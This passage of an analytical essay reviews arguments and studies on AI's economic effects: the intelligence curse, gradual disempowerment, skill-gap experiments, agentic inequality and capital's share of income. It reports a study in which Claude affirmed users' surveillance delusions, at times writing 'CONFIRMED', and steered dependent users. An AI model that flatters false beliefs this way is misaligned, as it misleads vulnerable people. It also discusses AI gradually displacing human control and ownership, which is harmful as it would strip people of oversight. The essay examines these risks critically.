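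The loss of control can then spread. The three companies ask for looser rules on AI in government offices and newsrooms, and the minister agrees. More officials and journalists lose their jobs, and wage taxes fall again. Schools get less money because their pupils will pay little tax, and those pupils grow up less able to question what the government's AI systems are doing.

But everyone in this country still has a vote. A party that promised to keep the training scheme could win the next election and pay for it out of the 90 billion. Real governments already spend heavily on people who bring in little revenue. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and can't go on strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. The precedent is limited, because most workers have parents and expect to retire, which gives them their own reasons to support pensions. Even so, it shows that a group can influence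 the state without being profitable to it.

### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Drago and Laine base their argument on rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. These states often do less to raise ordinary people's living standards than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, gets about a third of its state revenue from mining and has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. War and bad government account for much of that poverty, but Drago and Laine also blame incentives, because a government that can sell minerals has little financial reason to build schools.

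They expect an "intelligence curse" to be worse than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army, and it has some reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI could do the work of the ministries and the army, and it won't run out.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison. It argues that governments should pass the tax soon, before they lose their incentive to. But it also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which seems inconsistent with Oman's record.

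Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference in how the two governments treated their citizens by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to prevent it.

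Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove this threat too, because a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could detect and defeat an uprising. That may be right, but it changes the argument, because the danger then depends on whether the government still needs people to enforce its orders rather than on where it gets its money.

Resource-rich democracies are a better test for countries that already have free elections. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and has put its oil income into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. It ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that relatively democratic countries did not. Drago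 and Laine consider Norway hard to copy because it had an honest bureaucracy, working courts and a critical press before it found oil.

Few countries resemble Norway. But if AI profits go mainly to the United States, as Stiglitz expects, they will go to a country that was already a democracy, which makes Norway more relevant than the Congo. Norway is still an incomplete test, because it raises about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil and gas, and Norwegians still run the oil platforms, the ministries and the army. Its success shows that a democracy can get part of its revenue from a natural resource without neglecting its people, but not what would happen if it no longer needed their work at all.

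The comparison with oil may also exaggerate the windfall. The owner of an oilfield can keep rivals out, but AI companies can train competing models and push prices down. More of the gains would then go to the businesses and households that use AI. Drago and Laine, however, expect a few companies and states to keep control because advanced AI needs so much capital.

### What people could do about it

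One objection is that people, or companies owned by people, would still own the AI systems. Someone with no job but a good portfolio would still have some power, and could use AI to manage the portfolio as well as any expert. This objection is stronger for people who already have investments than for those who live on wages. A society that depended on investments would also depend more on the state's willingness to protect them. Property needs that protection today too, but a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, which she couldn't do if AI had replaced her.

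People can also lose control of something they still formally own. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how much it collects or what happens to the money. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument use this example to show how people might lose power while keeping their titles. But English kings gave up much of their power because others forced them to. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II fled after an invasion. This looks more like a takeover than a slow decline that nobody noticed.

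*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good for people. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and better decisions might increase their effective control over what happens to them. The response also raises the question of why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. AI could help people notice them. A town council, for example, could ask an AI adviser whether residents were losing their say over local services, and what to do about it.

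An aligned AI system serves whoever directs it. A ministry's system will advise the ministry, and a citizen with one assistant may face a department with ten thousand. Good advice also helps only if people act on it. Climate scientists have explained the danger of greenhouse gases for decades, and governments have responded, but have done much less than the scientists recommend. An adviser is most useful early on, while people still have the money and votes to act on its advice.

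Perhaps competition would force people to give up control whatever their advisers said. If one bank approves loans with no human staff, the others have to follow or lose customers. The law can stop this, because it binds all the banks. In the nineteenth century, laws got children out of the mines even though mine owners competed fiercely. Competition between countries is harder to control. Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI to give its citizens a basic income might fall behind states that didn't.

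That pressure is real, but it is stronger in some areas than in others. Denmark has taxed its people much more heavily than the United States has for decades, and it is still rich. A country can keep human teachers and judges without giving a foreign rival much of an advantage. Keeping human officers in charge of every weapon is riskier if an enemy's drones can react in a fraction of a second. Governments would therefore probably find it harder to keep humans in control of their armies than of their schools and courts.

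These objections don't refute much of the argument. It is reasonable to expect an employer that no longer needs workers to treat them worse, and a government that no longer needs their taxes to have less reason to invest in them. The least supported step is from these weaker incentives to a loss of control that people can't reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think that losses of influence over the economy, culture and the state could reinforce one another until they become irreversible. But the same connections can help people recover. Voters can tax AI profits and spend the money on schools, and people with money and education are better able to defend their votes. People start with a good deal of influence over all three, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think losses will spread faster than people can repair them.

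Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible ways that people could lose control without a takeover, but they don't estimate how strong the causal connections are. They recommend finding ways to measure human influence, which would help with such estimates. One useful sign would be whether governments that get more of their revenue from AI spend less on education and health than similar governments that get less. Without such evidence, the prediction that H, the number of important decisions that people can still change, will fall is much easier to defend than the prediction that it will fall close to zero and stay there.

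### Individual dependence on AI

A person can hand over decisions to AI long before society does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when the study came out, and their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

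Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner is manipulating her. Claude might wrongly confirm that he is, persuade her to care more about protecting herself than she otherwise would, or write an angry message that she sends and regrets. Chat transcripts rarely show what someone truly values or does next, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects.

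One Claude model filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Risk in the conversation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
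| Actions that conflict with the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In some of the severe cases, people believed they were victims of organised surveillance, and Claude told them they were right, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, users asked Claude what to do at every turn and followed its instructions. The risk depended heavily on the subject. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

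Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the harm had actually occurred. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%). In about 1 in 5,600 (0.018%), users had apparently acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. The true rates may be higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

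Even these low rates could affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for severely distorted beliefs would mean about 76,000 conversations daily. The ratings are also imprecise. When the researchers compared them with human judgements, more than 95% were within one level on the four-level scale. That standard counts a moderate case that the model rated severe as a success, which matters when severe cases are so rare. The study also doesn't compare chatbots with other sources of bad advice, such as friends, horoscopes and self-help books.

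In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles with Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings.

Users gave potentially disempowering conversations more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users had apparently acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs still approved. This gives some support to the claim in *Memetic Capture* that people may not notice what they have lost. But the evidence concerns the beliefs of a small number of people, not the tastes or values of a whole culture.

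Losing a skill is different from losing control. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

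A randomised experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, provides similar evidence. Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, so how people use AI seems to matter as much as whether they use it.

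Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Few people can navigate by the stars now that they have satellite navigation, but most are no less able to live as they want. The Polish result is more troubling because the doctors' skill is also a check on the software. If doctors can no longer find the growths themselves, they can't tell when the AI has missed one, and a hospital would have trouble giving up the software because its doctors couldn't do the work without it.

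Even so, individual dependence is weak evidence that society will lose control. A man who asks Claude to write every message to his girlfriend can still vote, join a union and sue his landlord. And a town full of people who have never used a chatbot would still lose influence if its main employer replaced them all with AI. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether institutions need people, and a conversation between one person and a chatbot provides very little evidence about that.

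Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two might connect. Before AI replaces workers entirely, people working with AI will compete with people working without it. If those who let AI make their value judgements get more done, employers may favour them, and more of society's important work will reflect values that no person chose. That could happen, but their data can't show whether it does, because they studied single conversations and didn't track the users at work.

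## Who gains more from using AI: those ahead or those behind

If people who work with AI outcompete people who work without it, the effect on inequality depends on whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more. Earlier computers mostly helped educated workers, and economists partly blame computers for rising wage inequality in the United States. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, could have a different effect because it does some of the writing and reasoning that used to set educated workers apart.

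### Toyama's claim about technology

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama helped start a Microsoft research laboratory in India, where he oversaw or took part in more than 50 projects that used digital technology to help poorer communities. Most of them "succeeded as research, but failed to have any real-world impact", he said in *Are we doomed by AI?*, a University of Michigan profile (Hindi, 2026). The obstacles included a lack of training, dysfunctional or corrupt organisations, and leaders who didn't care about the people they served.

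Toyama (2011) argued in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* that technology multiplies people's ability to do what they already want to do, but can't supply ability or good intentions where those are missing. A computer therefore helps a well-run school but does little for a badly run one, so giving both the same computers won't close the gap. Toyama's book *Geek Heresy* (2015) grew out of the same experience in international development.

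Toyama identifies access, capacity and motivation as three differences between people that lead technology to widen inequality. Richer people have better access because they can afford to buy, run and replace technology, and because companies design it for customers with money. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but almost all the software in use there in 2011 was in European languages. To show the effect of capacity, he imagines giving a university researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village the same internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more, thanks to education, contacts and confidence. Motivation is about what people want to do with the technology. In villages with a shared computer, the main users were young men who played games and watched films. Toyama doesn't blame them. Office workers rarely spend their evenings on self-improvement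 either, and people whose efforts have never paid off have little reason to expect that a language course will help them.

All three differences affected telecentres, which offered computers and internet access in poor villages. One in southern India saved a farmer's okra crop by putting him on a video call with an agricultural expert. But most telecentres couldn't cover their running costs, typically over $100 a month in rural areas, and many closed. Telecentres were often in the upper-caste part of a village, which kept lower-caste people away. The few that did well nearly always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

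Toyama also mentions that computers in American public libraries have helped poorer people in particular, which fits his claim less well. He attributes the contrast with India to better basic education and stronger institutions in the United States. That is plausible, but it suggests that technology can favour those who are behind once they know enough to use it.

He has since applied the claim to AI, which he called "no exception" in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Toyama* (2023). He said ChatGPT helps honest writers brainstorm and bad students cheat. He was "personally skeptical" when a Stanford study suggested that AI could significantly reduce wage inequality, because he thought the study's model relied on "rickety assumptions" (Hindi, 2026, *Can artificial intelligence reduce wage inequality?*). That is a reasonable complaint about a model, but it doesn't apply to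 experiments that measure how people perform with AI.

### Absolute gaps and ratios

Toyama's claim fits a simple formula:

result = existing capacity × multiplier

If AI triples the capacities of two people who start at 10 and 20, they reach 30 and 60. The gap between them grows from 10 to 30, but the stronger person's capacity is still twice the weaker person's. That ratio changes only if AI multiplies their capacities by different amounts.

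| Effect of AI (invented numbers) | Weaker person | Stronger person | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Triples both results | 30 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Multiplies the weaker result by 2 and the stronger by 3 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 3 |
| Multiplies the weaker result by 4 and the stronger by 3 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Adds 30 to both results | 40 | 50 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Does the whole task, to a standard of 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |

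Toyama writes that technology helps the rich get "proportionately richer", which could mean that everyone has the same multiplier. But his three differences imply that multipliers vary. Someone with no access to AI has a multiplier of 1, and someone who uses it only for games has a multiplier at work of little more than 1.

The choice between ratios and absolute gaps matters because they can move in opposite directions. Suppose one person's result is 10 and another's is 20. If AI multiplies the weaker result by 4 and the stronger by 3, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, but the gap doubles from 10 to 20. With the stronger result tripled, the gap would shrink only if AI multiplied the weaker one by more than 5. Ratios matter most when people compete for the same customers or votes, because they determine each person's share. Absolute amounts matter more when both people want to buy something at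 a fixed price. If a flat costs 50, neither person can afford it before AI, and only the stronger can after AI triples both results.

Toyama rejects the idea that technology helps everyone by the same amount or makes up for missing ability. His case was good for search engines, because people still had to know what to look for and what to do with the results. It seems weaker for chatbots, which can do a whole task for the user, such as writing a letter.

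### Customer support and office work

The best-known evidence against Toyama comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), a study of 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. Most of the workers were in the Philippines. Between late 2020 and early 2021, the company gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. During text chats, the assistant suggested replies that workers could send, edit or ignore.

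Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved about 0.5 more per hour, an increase of 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed in both absolute and relative terms. New workers also learned faster. After two months with the assistant, they did as well as workers who had spent more than six months in the job without it.

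Managers chose who got access and when, so this wasn't a randomised trial, but an earlier pilot that randomised about 50 workers produced similar results. The assistant's training probably explains much of the levelling. Its developers gave extra weight to top performers' chats, so it could pass on their methods to everyone else. The top performers had little to learn from their own methods, and the quality of their chats fell slightly, which could become a problem for later versions of the assistant that would be trained on those chats.

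*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. The trial covered 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job, and gave about half of them an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The workers with the lowest customer ratings beforehand improved most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These workers often handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant they spent longer away from each one. So the gap narrowed partly because the best workers got worse. The study measures an absolute gap, because it makes no sense to call a rating of 4 out of 5 twice as good as a rating of 2. The effects were also small, with access to the assistant raising the average rating by only 0.042 points.

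Workers within one company have already passed the same hiring process, so these trials can't show much about the gap between people with very different educations. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested that gap directly, with a newer model. In late 2025, the researchers recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and asked them to answer an email from an imaginary boss. Participants had to use several sources of information to work out what was wrong with a business, then propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

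Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary). AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, cutting the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139. The gap narrowed in absolute terms, which is a stronger result than a narrowing ratio.

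The remaining gap fits Toyama's claim about capacity. More educated people wrote more detailed instructions to the AI and organised their work with it better. Everyone then answered further questions about the same business problem without AI. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than similar people who hadn't, but scored 0.200 standard deviations below more educated people who had. People who used the assistant heavily produced good emails even when they put in little effort, but only those who had combined heavy use with sustained effort did much better on the later questions. This is more encouraging than the result for the Turkish students, whose exam scores fell after they practised with a chatbot. However, a single session of about twenty minutes can't show how years of using AI would affect people's skills.

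In many earlier experiments, AI helped weaker performers most. Cruces and colleagues cite one with 758 management consultants, in which the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. If two people started with scores of 10 and 20, those gains would raise their scores to 14.3 and 23.4, reducing the ratio from 2 to 1.64 and the gap from 10 to 9.1. But Cruces and colleagues also cite studies in which stronger performers gained more. In data on more than 160,000 software developers, the gains went mainly to experienced developers, and in a university debating competition, stronger debaters gained more from AI.

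### Business owners in Kenya

The best evidence for Toyama's view comes from a field experiment in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a working paper by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month study of 640 entrepreneurs, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive an AI business adviser that used GPT-4. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But the adviser made results nearly 10% worse for owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start, while those already doing well may have gained more than 15%.

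These changes are proportional, so the multipliers in the formula are about 0.9 and 1.15. Two businesses that would have earned 10 and 20 would earn 9 and 23, which raises the ratio from 2 to about 2.6 and the absolute gap from 10 to 14. This is amplification by both measures, whereas an equal multiplier would leave the ratio unchanged. The researchers are less sure of the gain at the top than of the difference between the two groups, so the exact numbers could well be off.

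The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but their results differed because of which advice they followed. An adviser might suggest cutting prices, advertising or stocking a new product, and any of these could be sensible for one shop and ruinous for another, so the owner has to know which suits theirs. A support worker has an easier decision, because the assistant suggests an answer to one customer's problem and the customer soon replies if it doesn't work.

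This suggests that the experiments can be reconciled: AI narrows differences between people when it can do the difficult part of a task, and magnifies them when the difficult part is deciding what to do with its output. Toyama's claim about capacity then holds for the part of the job people still do. That part has shrunk as models have improved, so a better model than GPT-4 might have reduced the weaker Kenyan businesses' losses. But this is uncertain, because even a better model would depend on what the owner told it about the shop.

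### Skill at using AI

The ability to use AI well may also become a source of inequality. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at a Texas university to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. Students with ChatGPT did better on average in the exam that followed, but neither their previous grades nor their prior knowledge of the subject predicted who gained most. The students who gained most were good at writing clear requests, checking the answers and refining them, while those who were bad at this gained little or even did worse.

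If that is right, AI could change who is ahead as well as by how much. A student with poor grades who questions ChatGPT carefully could overtake a better student who believes whatever it writes. The study is small, though, and students rated their own skill with language models in its survey, which confident people may overrate. Training might also help, since giving beginners a map of the topics to study made their results less unequal.

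In the long run, AI use could change people's underlying abilities too. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose how much effort to put in, and AI affects both their results and their skills. When their ability to use AI also develops over time, the population can split into high-skill and low-skill groups. This split is only a theoretical possibility, but it would fit the Argentine results if some people kept putting in effort and others let AI do the work.

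### From tools to agents

In all of these experiments, a person asked for help or received suggestions and then decided what to do. The results may not apply to AI agents, which leave fewer of those decisions to people. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of evidence from several fields, finds that the benefits vary widely between users and that not everyone reliably gains. Some of the variation favours people who are behind. For instance, AI systems that write up medical notes save the most time for doctors who were slow at it before.

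Early studies of programmers don't settle whether agents widen or narrow gaps in skill. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found that coding agents helped people finish an initial task but left them with a poorer understanding of their own code, so they were no better prepared to extend it without help. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted contributions that developers had made to software projects using agents. Core developers reviewed the agents' work more deeply, while occasional contributors tended to accept it even when the checks were incomplete. That looks like Toyama's difference in capacity, but core developers also know their projects better, and the study doesn't show how the two groups would have compared without agents.

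Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues argue in *Agentic Inequality* (2026, first circulated in 2025) that AI agents create a new kind of inequality through differences in their availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on price, language, law and technical skill. A useful agent also needs software that connects it to other systems, so access to a chatbot isn't enough. Quality includes how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, which databases and services it can use, and how it tends to behave. For example, an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once.

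Unlike using a tool, delegating work to AI agents doesn't take up the user's own time. Suppose two equally skilled translators can each finish 4 documents a day, or 12 with a good translation tool. If one can pay for 50 agents and the other for 5, and each agent finishes 10 documents a day, they produce 500 and 50, a tenfold difference due to money rather than skill. Someone still has to check the translations, and extra agents often help less than this example implies. Sharp and colleagues note that very similar agents tend to duplicate one another's work, and that several modest agents can sometimes outperform one advanced agent.

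Agents can also compete directly against each other. A company that owns a thousand flats might use agents to estimate the highest rent each tenant would accept. A tenant might ask her free agent whether a rent increase is fair. She is better informed than she was before AI, when she had no adviser, but she may still pay more because the company can now bargain hard with a thousand tenants at once. In a contest like this, better advice helps her only if the company's bargaining doesn't improve as much.

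AI tools have narrowed the gap between novices and experienced workers in support centres, but Sharp and colleagues doubt this will last once agents replace those tools. A novice benefits from an assistant because the company still needs a person in the chat. If an agent handles the whole chat, the novice may lose the job. The argument is reasonable, but it is a prediction, and agents could also help people who have never been able to afford an expert.

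### Who uses AI

Among Alibaba workers who received an AI assistant, newer workers and those with lower ratings tended to use it more, according to Ni and colleagues. Overall, 17.9% of those who received it never used it, and 6.2% used it in every chat. Toyama would expect the opposite pattern, with people who are already ahead making more use of AI even when everyone has access. The newer and lower-rated workers probably had the most to gain from the assistant, and their employer had already paid for it and put it on their screens.

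The evidence comparing companies favours Toyama's view. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys from the United States and other rich countries in which larger, younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. Those surveys mostly cover older kinds of AI. Chatbots are easier to adopt because a small shop can start using one without hiring a programmer.

Chatbots may be spreading more evenly between countries than earlier AI tools did. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing rapid growth of ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries, which they attribute to people being able to use it in ordinary language. But the gap in use can widen even when poorer countries grow faster. If use rises from 2% to 10% of people in a poor country and from 20% to 40% in a rich one, the rich country goes from ten times the poor country's rate to four times, but the absolute gap grows from 18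 to 30 percentage points. Agent use is even harder to compare. Sharp and colleagues describe many of the relevant technologies as largely unmeasured, and call for figures on agent use by income and by place. Without those figures, claims that agents are widening the gap between rich and poor countries are mostly guesses about prices and infrastructure.

Governments could also limit the AI available to other countries. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and Sharp and colleagues suggest that states might one day sell weaker versions of their agents abroad. A poor country could then have as many AI users as a rich one but less capable AI.

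### Where levelling could win

AI is most likely to narrow the gap between people where a cheap system does the job well enough that a better one adds little. Once an agent has filled in a benefits form correctly, for example, a more advanced agent can't improve on it, so a rich applicant gains nothing by paying extra. Poorer people would gain most, because they apply for benefits more often and seldom have an accountant. In a lawsuit or an auction, though, each side benefits from having a better agent than the other.

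Prices will also affect who gains. If basic agents become cheap, a new business could do work that once required a large staff. But companies that sell AI have an incentive to keep their best features for customers who pay more, and Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems but continuing inequality in the most valuable uses. They discuss a public agent that every citizen could use, or subsidies for private ones. The IMF's *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) similarly recommends funding and infrastructure to spread the ability to produce valuable AI predictions beyond traditional centres of power. Toyama's telecentres suggest that access alone may achieve little, although a chatbot that speaks the user's language and explains each step is easier to use than a village computer was in 2005.

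Even where AI levels people's performance, it may not level their pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, but they point out that a company whose novices become more productive might hire more of them or might develop AI that replaces them. If AI replaced them, the gains could go to the company's owners, and support workers who had caught up with the best workers could still lose their jobs.

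## How AI divides owners of capital from workers

When a company replaces a support worker with AI, some of the savings go to the firm that supplies the AI, some to customers if prices fall, and the rest to the company's shareholders. If this happens across the economy and nothing offsets it, the labour share (the part of national income that people receive for their work) falls. The rest of national income goes to owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and other productive assets.

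### How automation changes the labour share

Economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Suppose an economy has ten tasks and spends a tenth of its income on each. People do seven of them, so workers get 70% of income, which is called the labour share. If AI then takes over two of the seven, the labour share falls to 50%, and the people who used to do those two tasks compete for work in the remaining five, which holds down wages.

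Cheaper goods push workers' income back up, because customers who pay less for one thing can spend more on others, some of which people help to make. With a 50% share, workers get 65 if lower costs raise total income to 130, which is still less than before. If total income rises to 150, they get 75, which is more than before despite their smaller share. New tasks can then restore part of the share that workers lost. If two new tasks appear that only people can do, such as checking what the AI has done, people do seven tasks out of twelve and get 58% of income.

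However, spending may not stay equal across tasks. If a hospital could have its scans read for almost nothing, it would still need only so many scans, and would spend more of its budget on nurses. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it can raise labour's share of income even as machines take over more tasks. Whether it does depends largely on how well capital can replace the labour that is still needed.

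### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour measures how much firms change their mix of the two when relative prices change. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms then use 5% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is about 2.

The elasticity also determines who gains when capital accumulates. If capital per worker grows by a factor k and the elasticity is σ, the ratio of owners' income to workers' income is multiplied by k^(1 − 1/σ). In the hypothetical economy below, total income starts at 100, and capital quadruples while the number of workers stays the same.

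| Case | Owners' income | Workers' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before capital grows | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Capital × 4, elasticity 0.5 | 20 | 122 | 86% |
| Capital × 4, elasticity 1 | 70 | 104 | 60% |
| Capital × 4, elasticity 2 | 112 | 84 | 43% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, most of the extra machines stand idle because there aren't enough people to run them. The return on each machine falls by almost 90%, so owners earn less from four machines than they did from one. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls by only 30%, and owners' total income nearly triples. If capital quadruples again, the labour share falls to 27%. Workers earn more in absolute terms at every step, so a falling labour share doesn't by itself mean anyone is poorer.

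Most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. A 2019 review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found this result robust for the United States. The low elasticity helps explain why labour's share of income stayed fairly stable for so long.

### Inequality without limit

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect AI to push the elasticity above one. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) revisits the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because a hammer loses value when there are too few workers to use it, so accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages. Robots that can work without people would remove this check on inequality.

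Trammell and Patel assume full automation, meaning that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but nearly all income would go to owners. Income inequality would then depend on who owns which assets. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to about the level of wealth inequality. But poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which are unlikely to gain much from automation. The richest 1% own 54% of the public stock held by households, while the bottom half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini could therefore reach about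 0.95. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel don't expect inequality to stabilise even at 0.95, because they expect people to save at different rates and earn different returns. Suppose one family has $10 million and earns 8% a year, while another has $100,000 and earns 5%, and both reinvest everything. The first family starts out 100 times richer and is about 400 times richer after fifty years. Large investors can already buy into private companies that small savers can't, and the share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, importing machines that make their plentiful labour more productive.

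Even with capable machines, the argument holds only if existing owners keep their property, wars and spendthrift heirs don't break up the fortunes, and governments don't redistribute much. Trammell and Patel state these conditions fairly explicitly, and they don't claim to know when full automation will arrive.

### Criticisms and replies

The economist Brian Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share of income can rise and still stop well short of 100%. He accepts that AI may make it easier to substitute machines for workers, but says the labour share reaches zero only if machines replace people perfectly at everything or capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. For capital to keep growing, the return on each new machine has to cover the value the machine loses and leave enough to make people willing to save, which Albrecht puts at 3–5% a year.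 He thinks AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year, because fast progress makes it obsolete quickly. The return would then have to stay above roughly 33% however many machines there were. If it ever fell below that, the capital share might settle at 70% or 80%.

A robot factory could pass that threshold if it built its own equivalent in less than three years, but nobody knows whether that is possible. Shortages of land or energy might eventually stop the growth, but the income could then go to landowners rather than workers. Albrecht has a good case against a labour share of zero but a weaker one against great inequality, since a capital share of 80% would leave workers with 20% of income, about a third of their share at the start of the table above.

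Other critics argue that people will always pay for some things because a human does them, such as concerts. Trammell replied in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), where he first shows how strong this objection is. He imagines people whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they have and L is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can give them up to ten times as much satisfaction, but people tire of them. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect how much people value one more unit, labour gets 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Owners' machines would become so plentiful that they earned almost nothing.

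Trammell doubts that this will happen, because people don't tire of everything that machines provide. An army wants more weapons than its enemy has, however many that is, and a philanthropist can always find another cause. Human services also take up time. People might skip even a free concert if machine-made entertainment were a much better way to spend the evening. The argument about time is more convincing for entertainment than for nursing or childcare, where another person's attention may be much of what the customer wants. But even if human services keep the labour share high, a few star performers could get most of the money. Wages in the American arts, entertainment and recreation sector now total less than 0.6% of GDP.

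A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected, in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, that humans might not remain the owners, because new kinds of capital would appear quickly and AI systems would understand them better than human investors do. The human share of capital could then fall to roughly zero. If so, the widening gap between people that Trammell and Patel describe would be a stage on the way to domination by AI. The heirs in their essay would inherit the galaxies only if AI systems continued to respect human property.

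### Milanovic's four classes

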